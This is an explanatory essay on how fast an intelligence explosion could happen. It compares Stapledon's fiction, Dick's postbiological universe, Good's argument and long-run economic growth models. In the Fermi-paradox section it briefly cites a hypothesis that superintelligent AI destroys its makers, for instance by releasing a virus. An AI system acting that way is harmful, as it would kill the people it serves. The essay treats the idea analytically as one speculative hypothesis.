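# Whether an intelligence explosion could happen far faster than Stapledonian time scales

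## Stapledonian time scales and the idea of an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) systems accelerate progress in AI so much that years of advances arrive within months or less. An older way of thinking about the future of mind has intelligence changing over millions or billions of years, through evolution, catastrophe and the slow growth of cultures. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick named this way of thinking after the British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950). Whether intelligence could transform itself far faster than Stapledon imagined depends partly on computers and research, and partly on what "fast" means, since a thousand years and a month are both tiny compared with a billion years.

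### Stapledon's slow river

Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) is a novel written as a history, narrated by one of the last human beings through the brain of a writer of Einstein's day. SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf* puts its span at two billion years. Eighteen human species rise and fall in that time, ours being the first, and progress is uneven. De Abaitua's *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* describes the plot as a causal chain of civilisations rising and falling, and Stapledon calls three of the falls Dark Ages. His narrator compares the human career to "a great sluggish river, broken very seldom by rapids".

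At first, greater intelligence arises mostly by chance. Miners in Patagonia, the last great civilisation of the First Men, lose control of a machine that releases atomic energy. The explosion spreads until only thirty-five of two hundred million people remain alive, on a ship near the North Pole. Their descendants survive as a remnant for some ten million years. Then a burst of inherited variations appears among them, and a new environment favours the useful ones for about a hundred thousand years, producing a second, cleverer species that nobody planned.

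Stapledon's later species redesign themselves, much like the machines people would later write about. The Third Men, who are expert breeders, set out to make a "super-brain". After several thousand years of work they produce one creature, which lives for four years. After four more centuries of failure they grow a brain that fills a concrete turret forty feet across. It needs almost fifty years to reach the level of a bright adolescent, and ten more to learn everything its makers can teach. Three thousand years into its life, it designs about ten thousand improved versions of itself and has its own brain rebuilt on a larger plan. These Great Brains do science successfully for roughly another three thousand years, until new lines of research become hard to find. They decide that larger brains alone will not help, and spend thousands more years, many of them fruitless, producing a better-balanced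 successor, the Fifth Men. The whole process, from the first experiment to the new species, takes more than ten thousand years.

Minds that build better minds were already in fiction in 1930. Much of the delay in Stapledon's version comes from working with living material, because an embryo has to grow, a child has to learn, and a design's flaws may take years to appear. Other episodes are slower still. The Sixteenth Men need a hundred million years to make their successors, who then need only a few hundred thousand years to make theirs. The Fourteenth Men repeatedly rise from savagery to world civilisation and fall back again for three hundred million years.

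Stapledon's novel is not evidence about the real future. He wrote in his preface that the book was an essay in myth, not a prophecy, and he was free to choose durations that suited the story. But the novel reflects an assumption that seemed natural when he wrote it, that a better mind has to be bred or grown.

In *Star Maker*, Stapledon (1937) extended the scale again, to up to a hundred billion years and the minds of many other worlds. All of human history becomes "but a flicker in one day of the lives of stars". Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, notes that fiction on this scale tends to reduce the human story to "a footnote to a footnote". Compressing time this much also hides differences in speed. In the Penguin edition of *Last and First Men*, one chapter covers most of a billion years in eleven pages, and at that rate a reader could not tell a change that took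 ten thousand years from one that took ten weeks.

Stapledon's name now stands for very long time scales, but by 1948 he had come to expect rapid change in the near future. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (Crawford, 2012) summarises a lecture to the British Interplanetary Society in which Stapledon argued that cultural and technical change was speeding up, and that "the river of human life has reached a precipice". He thought humanity might soon destroy itself, fall under a worldwide tyranny, or found a much better kind of society. Crawford's account of the lecture does not mention thinking machines.

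### Dick's definition

Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, turned Stapledon's name into a rule of method. His subject was the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He complained that most people think no further ahead than a lifetime, that historians span only a few thousand years, and that astronomers, who do think in billions, mostly confine themselves to the physical universe. By his definition a Stapledonian time scale is an astronomical one that also "takes into account the evolution of biology and culture". He set it beside the others in a short table:

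| Scale | Span |
|---|---|
| Human | 100 years |
| Historical | 10,000 years |
| Anthropological | 10 million years |
| Geological | 5 billion years |
| Astronomical | 14 billion years |
| Stapledonian | Biology and culture on the astronomical scale |

The last row has no number of its own because it differs from the row above only in subject. Studying how a star changes over ten billion years is astronomical thinking, while asking what would become of a civilisation beside that star over the same period is Stapledonian thinking. The term therefore specifies how far ahead one looks but not how fast events happen, and Dick held that culture can transform intelligence within thousands of years. Still, no row is shorter than a century, so the table is too coarse to show an intelligence explosion, which could begin and end within a few years.

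### Good's argument and a working definition

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would then occur and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

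His better-known version came six years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument a definition to start from. With the wording that organism.earth's page of quotations from Good reproduces, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
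3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The third step is sound for at least one round. If people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to design a better machine. The fourth step needs more support than Good gave it in this passage, because it requires each improvement to add enough design skill to make the next one possible, and it requires the rounds to be quick. Stapledon's Great Brains far surpass their makers, design improved brains and eventually design their own replacements, but this takes them thousands of years. Good's argument gives a reason to expect machines to keep improving once they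 pass us, but it does not establish how fast they would improve.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. ("R&D" is research and development.) The group includes academic computer scientists and economists as well as researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Their definition doesn't require a machine that beats every person at everything, so the acceleration could start while AI systems still had serious weaknesses. The baseline is the rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years, so if research went twelve times as fast, a year's worth of that progress would take a month.

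That is a looser notion than some others, which require progress that keeps accelerating without outside help, or growth faster than any exponential. Its boundaries are also somewhat vague. Chan and colleagues concede that it is tricky to define precisely what would count, and leave that to future work.

### How people make an AI system, and why software changes faster than hardware

A modern AI system consists of a very large collection of adjustable numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The numbers start out more or less random. During training, computers run examples through the system, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and change the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained to predict what comes next in text. In later stages,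 it attempts problems, in mathematics or programming for instance, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to successful attempts.

The process needs compute, data and algorithms. Compute is computing power, which in practice means specialised chips in large data centres. Developers use it to train systems, run them and test research ideas. Data are the examples and practice problems. Algorithms are the methods, such as how a system's numbers are arranged and how training adjusts them. Chan and colleagues use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, that is, the data, algorithms, code and research processes.

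Researchers improve all this by trial. Somebody proposes a change to the training method, codes it, tests it on a small model and, if the results look good, includes it in the next large training run. One measure of their success is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Chan and colleagues rely on an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a year from now a developer could match today's system with about a sixth of the compute.

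Hardware takes longer to upgrade than software. A better chip has to be designed and manufactured before anyone can use it, and a larger stock of chips needs buildings and electricity. Chan and colleagues describe manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A software improvement can skip these steps. Once a developer has trained a better system, it can copy the system onto chips it already owns and put the copies to work on the next improvement almost immediately. This is the biggest difference from Stapledon's version, in which the first Great Brain needed sixty years to learn what its teachers knew, and each of its successors had to grow in its own turret. A trained AI system is a set of numbers in a file, so each copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

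The largest delay in improving software is probably the training run, which can take three months or more for the most advanced systems. Developers can avoid some of this delay by training an existing model further instead of starting afresh, though it is unclear how much. Even so, three months is short compared with the time it takes to build a chip factory. For that reason, and because AI systems are getting better at software research, Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which software improves without any growth in computing hardware.

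### How short is short?

If machines took five thousand years to overtake human intelligence, the change would still be an instant on Dick's astronomical scale. The claim that intelligence could transform itself far faster than Stapledonian time scales is therefore so modest that a person can accept it and still think talk of an intelligence explosion is nonsense. Real disagreement starts when someone names a duration, because shorter durations are harder to establish.

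| Duration of the transition | Share of a billion years | What its defender has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Millennia | Millionths | That machines can eventually match human minds, and that technology keeps changing faster than biology |
| Centuries | Ten-millionths | That technical progress continues at something like its modern pace |
| Decades | Hundred-millionths | That AI takes over much of research, with time to build new chip factories along the way |
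| Years | Billionths | That AI speeds up AI research faster than new ideas become harder to find |
| Months | Less than a billionth | The same on almost fixed hardware, with each round of improvement taking weeks or less |

Evidence that a transition could happen over a long period does little to show that it could happen over a shorter one. The history of civilisation is a good guide to what can happen in a few thousand years, but it has no bearing on whether developers can cut a three-month training run to three days. Likewise, an objection to a fast transition may not apply to a slower one. If AI research cannot get far without new chips, that is a strong objection to a transition within months, but not to one within decades, since people can build a great many chips in thirty years.

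Only the two shortest durations fit naturally with an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. A transition spread evenly over a century would involve no such compression, although a burst lasting a few months could still occur within a longer transition.

When a transition starts is a separate question from how long it lasts. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and none arrived. That counts against his sense of timing, but it isn't evidence about how fast progress would be once such a machine existed. In *Last and First Men*, the remnant of the First Men waits ten million years before the next human species starts to form, which then takes only about a hundredth as long. A machine transition might likewise start next year and take a century, or start in five hundred years and take a single year. The share of AI research that AI systems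 can already do is evidence about the starting date. The duration depends more on how much each improvement helps with the next, and on how long each round of improvement takes.

People confuse the two partly because they measure from different starting points. The transition has already lasted about eighty years if it began with the first electronic computers in the 1940s, but it has not started if it begins when AI systems can do all of AI research without human help. A forecast that "it will take three years" therefore means little until the forecaster specifies the start and end points. One reasonable choice is to start when AI systems visibly speed up AI research and to end at Good's threshold, when machines far surpass the cleverest people at every intellectual task.

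## Why a view over billions of years already implies a short transition

Steven Dick, who named the Stapledonian time scale, wanted people to think about intelligence over billions of years. When he did so, he concluded that biological civilisations give way to machines within a few thousand years of inventing the computer, and perhaps within a few hundred. He thought such transitions were normal, so nobody can use his time scale to dismiss a transition lasting centuries on the ground that intelligence changes over millions of years.

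He called the result a postbiological universe, one in which most intelligence is artificial. He based his argument on how old civilisations could be, how long they last and how fast culture changes, along with a principle about the direction of that change.

### Dick's argument

Dick first estimated how old other civilisations could be. He took the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and assumed that the oldest Sun-like stars formed within about its first billion years. If intelligence then took another five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the first intelligent beings appeared about seven and a half billion years ago, and the first in our own galaxy four to five billion years ago. Including other astronomers' estimates, he gave a range of 1.7 to 8 billion years for the maximum age. (The 1.7 billion figure is an estimate of the median age, so it probably understates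 the maximum.) In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), the astronomer Milan Ćirković reviews calculations that support a similar conclusion. He gives the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way as 6.4 billion years, about 1.9 billion more than Earth's. These ages don't show that any of the planets are inhabited, and Dick claims only that civilisations, if they exist, could be extremely old.

Whether they reach such ages depends on how long they survive. In the Drake equation, a formula for the number N of technological civilisations in the galaxy, the lifetime of such a civilisation is the last term, L:

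N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each system. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent and develops technology. Our only data point for L is ourselves, which shows only that L can be at least 100 years. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Frank Drake tended to assume about a million years, and even some pessimists assumed 10,000.

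Dick tried to improve the estimate of L, the lifetime of a technological civilisation, by looking at natural disasters. An impact that could bring down civilisation might occur every 300,000 years, and extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. If civilisations can't survive such events, L could be anything from 100 years to tens of millions. If they can, it could be billions. He thought it "unduly pessimistic" to suppose that a man-made catastrophe could wipe out civilisation. That judgement is more about nuclear war than about AI.

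His next premise is that culture changes much faster than biology. By his account, the human brain has kept the same size and structure for 100,000 years, while people went from stone tools to space travel. Culture can therefore drastically alter a civilisation in thousands of years rather than millions. Dick admitted that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution existed even for Earth, and that he was extrapolating current trends.

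Dick proposed the Intelligence Principle to explain where those trends lead. It holds that cultures change mainly through the effort to preserve, increase and pass on knowledge and intelligence. He concluded that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He reasoned that knowledge gives a society a competitive advantage, so one that could raise its intelligence but chose not to would risk losing to a rival, or to AI itself. He expected machines to be the main route because genetic engineering has to work within the structure of the brain.

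Putting all this together, Dick set out what to expect for different values of L, counting from roughly the time when a civilisation acquires radio and electronic computers:

| L in years | Stage of cultural evolution | Prospects for finding anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but comparable to ours, so searches for radio or light signals could work |
| 100 to 1,000 | Machine–biology hybrid | Searchers need a mixture of methods |
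| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Direct contact by radio or light is unlikely |

The boundaries are less exact than they look in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Dick put the threshold at "a few hundred or a few thousand years".

### One in a million

Dick worked out how rare biological civilisations would be. If civilisations arise at a steady rate and each lasts a billion years, but is biological for only the first thousand, then one in a million is biological at any moment. If the biological phase lasts only 100 years, the share is one in ten million.

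This result comes mostly from the billion-year timescale. If the biological phase lasted ten million years, 99 per cent of civilisations would still be postbiological. Machines can therefore predominate in an old universe without a rapid transition. Dick assumed a short biological phase, based on human history and a few forecasts, and the ratio adds no support for that assumption.

The ratio also assumes that civilisations survive, but Dick's conclusion holds even if a great many die out early, provided that the few survivors last a very long time. Suppose that 99 in every 100 die out at the end of a thousand-year biological phase. A hundred civilisations then spend a total of 100,000 years in that phase, while the one survivor spends almost a billion years as a machine civilisation, so only about one in ten thousand of the civilisations alive at any moment is biological. Even if just one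 in a million survived, about half of those alive at any moment would be postbiological.

### Schneider's short window

The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches a similar duration with a simpler argument. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay first published in 2016, she writes that the transition from biological to postbiological "may take only a few hundred years". She calls this the "short window observation", according to Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots*. If she is right, much of a civilisation's biological period is already over when it learns to signal to the stars.

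Schneider expects machines to surpass biological brains, partly because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Skull size and metabolism also limit a brain, and an AI can run in many places at once. These are reasons to think that machines will overtake us eventually, but they don't show whether that will take fifty years or five thousand. Her estimate of a few hundred years relies on the human case, which she acknowledges is the only example we have. Humans have gone from radio to capable AI in little more than a century, but we haven't yet become postbiological, so her figure is partly a forecast about ourselves that she extends to other civilizations.

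Schneider's claim differs from Dick's in two ways. *Alien minds* (Schneider, 2015) limits it to the most sophisticated civilisations, which could be postbiological even if most civilisations were not. Her Nautilus essay also applies the word "postbiological" to a living brain that becomes superintelligent through purely biological enhancement. Stapledon's Great Brains would qualify by that standard, since their makers grew them from living tissue. The two writers' views are not really independent, because Schneider names Dick among the people who share hers.

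### How well the premises hold up

Dick took his expectations about AI largely from three enthusiasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that machines would become as complex as people within a century and then go far beyond us. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to have their brains scanned and live on as software. The physicist Frank Tipler wrote in 1994 that we should be able to build a machine as intelligent as a human in "thirty-odd years", or about now. Dick could base conclusions about the whole universe on these seemingly flimsy forecasts because he didn't need them to be accurate. Even if Moravec's century turned into nine, the change would still fall within Dick's thousand years.

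Dick did have to assume that machines could match human intelligence. He conceded that this was contentious and suggested that it becomes more plausible the more time a civilisation has, though more time helps only if the problem can be solved. But an argument about speed depends on what machines can do, and a machine that outdid people at science and engineering would transform a civilisation whether or not it had a mind in the full philosophical sense.

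A more serious worry is that people might refuse. Dick himself wrote that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate the "moral and ethical brakes on technological inertia". He pointed out that the American controversy over abortion is small compared with the replacement of the species, and that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama already wanted governments to regulate biotechnology, a much milder change. In 1966, Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway described a drastic brake of this kind, in which a society keeps its machines well below its own intellectual level and destroys them or wipes their memories at regular intervals.

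Dick answered that such objections may lose their force over the longer term "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". That is close to circular, since a society that successfully held back its machines would be a counterexample to the principle. The better reply is that a ban has to hold everywhere for as long as the civilisation lasts, and a thousand years gives it many chances to fail. On that reasoning, moral objections matter much less to Dick's forecast than to forecasts of a transition within a few years, because a forty-year ban would prove those forecasts wrong but barely change his.

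The Intelligence Principle also conflates gaining knowledge with raising intelligence. Societies constantly try to increase their knowledge, and Dick's everyday examples, such as better education and better information, are about knowledge. But by intelligence he mainly means a trait of the species that depends on the brain, and he says it hasn't changed in 100,000 years. The long record is therefore evidence that people pursue knowledge, but it contains no case of a society raising the intelligence of its species. The idea that any society would do so once it could is a guess, though I. J. Good's argument about machines designing better machines makes it a reasonable one.

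Improvement may not go on for ever. Ćirković's *Permanence* examines an idea from Karl Schroeder's novel of the same name, that intelligence is an adaptation like any other and fades when the environment stops rewarding it. In the novel, crocodiles will outlast any humans who settle in their swamp, because crocodiles only have to swim and eat. A species that mastered its technology completely might likewise stop needing to think about it. Ćirković doesn't endorse this, and sees no clear reason why an advanced civilisation couldn't keep adding safeguards against such a decline, each ready to take over when the others fail. More recently, *Post-postbiological evolution?* (Ćirković 2018) argues that many postbiological paths would eventually lead back to some reunion with the living world. Either outcome would reduce the share of machine civilisations in Dick's ratio, but neither would slow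 the original transition.

Ćirković has firmer doubts about expansion. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he argues that the urge to spread and fill every niche comes from natural selection, so a civilisation that has left biology behind has no obvious reason to keep it. He thinks such a civilisation is more likely to be a "city-state", which stays compact and concentrates on using its resources well, than an "empire-state", which colonises without limit. His argument is compatible with Dick's, since he quotes the Intelligence Principle as something that might replace the old biological drives. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury go further and assume the principle. A computer at temperature T can process at most E/(kT ln 2) bits of information with energy E, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so a computer at 30 kelvin could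 do ten times as much with the same energy as one at 300. They infer that civilisations focused on computing would move towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy. A drive to improve could thus lead a civilisation there without any wish to conquer the rest of the galaxy.

### Where is everybody?

If old civilisations are common, we might expect to have seen one, yet we haven't. This is the Fermi paradox. Ćirković's 2009 review gives a range of one million to 100 million years for settling the galaxy. The average Earth-like planet has had a head start on us of 1.9 billion years, nineteen times the longest of those estimates.

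Speeding up the transition to machine intelligence hardly affects this arithmetic, because cutting it from 5,000 years to five would shorten even the quickest settlement by at most half a per cent. The outcome of the transition matters more. Dick expected machines to tolerate vacuum, radiation and strong acceleration, and they can wait out long journeys, so old machine civilisations should fill a galaxy more easily than living travellers would. That makes the silence more puzzling, unless machines don't want to travel or something stops them from existing.

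The astronomer Michael Garrett suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI destroys civilisations before they can settle a second planet. Superintelligence could arrive within decades, he argues, whereas a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere may take centuries. Until then everyone shares one planet, where AI-driven weapons could start a nuclear war or a superintelligence could release a deadly virus. His argument depends on a fast transition, because a slow enough one would give civilisations time to settle other planets first.

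Garrett estimates L at 100 to 200 years. He multiplies the astronomical terms of the Drake equation to get 0.1 and assumes an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and technological terms, so N is about 0.01 × L, or one to two civilisations in the galaxy at a time. That is consistent with our having detected no others, but so are many other combinations of values. If the biological terms were a thousand times smaller, which some biologists would still call generous, civilisations could last 100,000 years and N would again be about one.

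Garrett's proposal also has to work almost without exception. On his optimistic numbers, a new civilisation appears in the galaxy every hundred years, or ten million in a billion years. If even one of them escaped and spread, the silence would end. Ćirković objects more generally that answers of this kind need many unconnected local causes to have the same result. A superintelligence that killed its makers would also still exist afterwards. Garrett acknowledges that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to space, so his proposal requires that the machines perish too, or never leave.

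A year later Garrett offered a gentler explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, supposes that we can detect a civilisation only while its technology lies between a lower and an upper level, the upper one a million times the lower. A millionfold improvement is about twenty doublings, so the period of visibility is twenty times the doubling time:

| Doubling time of technology | Period of visibility |
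|---|---|
| 100 years | About 2,000 years |
| 25 years | About 500 years |
| 5 years | About 100 years |
| 1 year | About 20 years |

On this model, a civilisation can last for aeons but be visible for only two decades. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter", though he grants that long-lived beacons, pauses in development or the cost of replacing old equipment could lengthen the window. The model explains well why radio searches find nothing, but it is less able to explain why nobody has come here. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it is hard to see why a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry wouldn't send out at least some quiet probes, if only to preserve knowledge or observe rare living worlds.

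Rapid AI progress leads to a civilization's early death in one of Garrett's papers and to its long, undetectable survival in the other. Both outcomes fit what astronomers have observed, so we can't use the lack of detected signals to determine which paper is right or how rapid the progress was.

### Centuries, but not years

Dick's argument makes a decent case for a transition within centuries or a few thousand years. It assumes that machines can match human intelligence and that at least some lasting civilisations build them. If both hold, the pace of technology on Earth makes it hard to believe that building such machines would take millions of years. The case is weaker for a few centuries than for a few thousand years, because only one civilisation is known and nobody knows whether it is typical.

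The argument does not similarly support a transition within years. Dick's principle is that intelligence will improve wherever it can, but it does not specify how quickly. His thousand years also cover the whole period from the first computers to the dominance of machines, including any time spent waiting for the decisive inventions. A civilisation that waited 990 years and then changed in ten would be in the same row of his table as one that changed gradually over the whole period.

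Even spectacular discoveries would reveal little about the speed of the transition. Suppose astronomers found a fair sample of a thousand civilisations that each last a billion years, and all of them were postbiological. They could conclude with about 95 per cent confidence that the biological phase lasts less than three million years. To lower that limit to a century, they would need a sample of about thirty million civilisations, and they still would not know how quickly the biological phase ended. For now, we can measure the speed of change only in our own civilisation.

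## What the long record of economic growth says about speed

Our own civilisation has left a long, if patchy, record of how fast it has changed. The simplest measure is how long the world economy takes to double in size. The AI researcher Paul Christiano lists the doublings of the last two thousand years in *Hyperbolic growth*, using estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong stitched together:

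| Year in which the doubling ended | Approximate length in years |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Someone who saw these figures in 1975 might have expected the next doublings to take ten years, then five, then one. The argument from history rests on that expectation and on a theory of why growth speeds up. An intelligence explosion concerns progress in AI, so an economy that doubled every year would not itself be one. But if the pace of change has been rising for thousands of years, a sudden leap seems less like a break with the past.

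### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer provided a theory in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He began with a peculiarity of ideas, which is that an invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history population rose to whatever number the available technology could feed. His simplest model works like this:

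1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate g × p, where p is the population and g is the average person's contribution.
2. Better technology raises incomes. Population then grows until the crowding of the land pushes incomes back to subsistence.
3. If land accounts for a third of output, the population that technology can support rises with the cube of technology. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology does.
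4. So population grows at a rate of 3 × g × p, which is proportional to population itself.

In ordinary exponential growth, the percentage growth rate is constant. In Kremer's model, the growth rate doubles when the population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before and, mathematically, the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. By those estimates, population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 per cent a year. Across the record, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another before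 1500, and found that those with larger initial populations had developed technology faster. That comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on estimates of tiny changes in the world's growth rate thousands of years ago.

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and extrapolated it to an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking. His own fitted line implies that today's population of about eight billion would grow by about 4 per cent a year, roughly four times the real rate. He had expected some slowdown, and a fuller version of his model allows people to have fewer children as they get richer.

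### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked at much the same history and modelled it as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000, each period has its own growth mode with a fixed doubling time. A new mode starts in a small part of the economy and keeps its own speed until it dominates the whole. His preferred fit has three modes:

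| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson also treated the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years, and growth under foraging was about 150 times faster than that. If a new economic mode sped up growth by one of these three ratios, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

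These figures are far less certain than they look. Hanson's other model, which fits the data almost as well, gives a current doubling time of 15 years and a next one of anywhere from about eighteen days to four years. The date of the next mode is just as uncertain. If each mode enlarged the economy by about as much as the previous ones did, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, but a slightly different assumption gives 2067 or 2075. The 6.3-year figure has also held up badly so far, since the doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took nearly twenty years. In a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days, and that degree of confidence seems about right.

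However, Hanson's model shows that a person can reject Kremer's smooth curve and still expect a sudden acceleration. Even if the new growth mode were slow, with the economy doubling every two years, the economy would double twenty times in forty years.

### Roodman's projected date

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which David Roodman wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds random shocks to the smooth curve. His data run from 10,000 BC, when he puts the world's population at four million, each living on the equivalent of $400 a year, to 2019, when world output was about $74 trillion.

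Roodman illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In one generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Investment also quadruples, so in the next generation it adds four units to each input instead of one. Every input triples from two to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. This runaway growth would not happen if technology grew at a fixed rate regardless of investment, as it does in the older growth models that economists still teach.

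When Roodman ran his fitted model forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047. The 95 per cent confidence range for that median was 2031 to 2063. The probability that output would never become infinite was about one in 10^69.

The true uncertainty about the date must be much wider than sixteen years either way, and Roodman doesn't claim otherwise. His range shows only how precisely the data fix the median date. It leaves out random events that could bring the actual date forward or push it back, and it depends on the equation being right. His own tests suggest that the equation is at least incomplete. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Similar tests showed that output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, and that growth since 1990 has been surprisingly slow.

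Roodman does not expect output to become infinite either. He notes that real inventions take time to spread, and that when he added natural resources to a related model, the explosion used them up and the economy collapsed. The philosopher Toby Ord treats such infinities similarly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A model can describe a long period of growth well and still stop being accurate before the date when its curve becomes vertical.

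### Guesswork about the distant past

All these models rely on early population figures that nobody measured. What We Owe the Future's review of long-run data, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), describes the method behind all six of its candidate datasets as "educated guess-work". Ben Garfinkel wrote in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came ultimately from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

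Kremer had argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he found. That may be true, but it doesn't help if the early figures contain hardly any information. Christiano, who defended the smooth curve in the comments on Garfinkel's post, offered a calculation that shows how much depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If the population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. In Kremer's table it multiplied by only about 42, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which is close enough to 42 that there may have been little acceleration before modern times.

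Garfinkel thought it at least as likely that growth jumped once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Before then, nearly everyone farmed, most energy came from plants and muscles, and organised research contributed almost nothing. The one-time arrival of crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, may also account for much of the population growth after 1500. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a jump harder to explain, since something must have caused them all at about the same time. He also pointed out that a model with several modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong.

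Garfinkel fitted the data up to 1700 and could not rule out either plain exponential growth or a moderate acceleration. Roodman replied in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a moderate acceleration would be enough for an explosion. In his own fit, which includes the modern period, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. That is weaker than Kremer's relationship but still leads to an explosion if it continues.

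Roodman also found it quite plausible that growth comes in jumps, and noted that Hanson's jumps point to an explosion as well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued similarly in *A note on historical economic growth*, though he conceded that his case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth curve. It would probably be much weaker, because the jump view rests on only two economic transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. These show that jumps can happen, but they are a very poor basis for estimating when the next will come or how fast growth will be afterwards, and there may never be a third.

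### The missing researchers

The slowdown since the 1960s is harder to dismiss, because the modern data are good. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is about this slowdown.

Kremer's feedback loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, who then have extra ideas. Once richer families began to have fewer children, output kept rising but no longer produced inventors at the old rate. The consequences are worse under an amendment by the economist Charles Jones, which Kremer discusses. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, the growth rate of technology eventually depends on the population's growth rate rather than its size. Technical progress would then slow towards zero if the population levelled off.

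AI might repair the loop. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than ten or twenty years would require radical changes in human fertility, but that this might not hold if machines could substitute for human labour. A company could spend its income on chips and run more AI researchers on them. Ord models the amount of AI labour as the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems, so better software adds to the workforce even without more chips. The loop could also run much faster than before, because raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while copying a trained system takes very little time. A report from Open Philanthropy likewise found that, on one plausible economic view, sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth.

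This reply explains why growth stopped accelerating and what might make it accelerate again. But it works only if AI systems can do nearly all of the research, since otherwise the number of human researchers would still limit growth. The extra research must also keep producing useful results. We can't determine from records of ancient populations whether either condition holds.

### Why today's growth can't last

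Karnofsky shows in *This Can't Go On* that the economy cannot keep growing by a few per cent a year for long by historical standards, let alone Stapledonian ones. Indefinite growth at that rate is therefore not the safe forecast it may seem to be.

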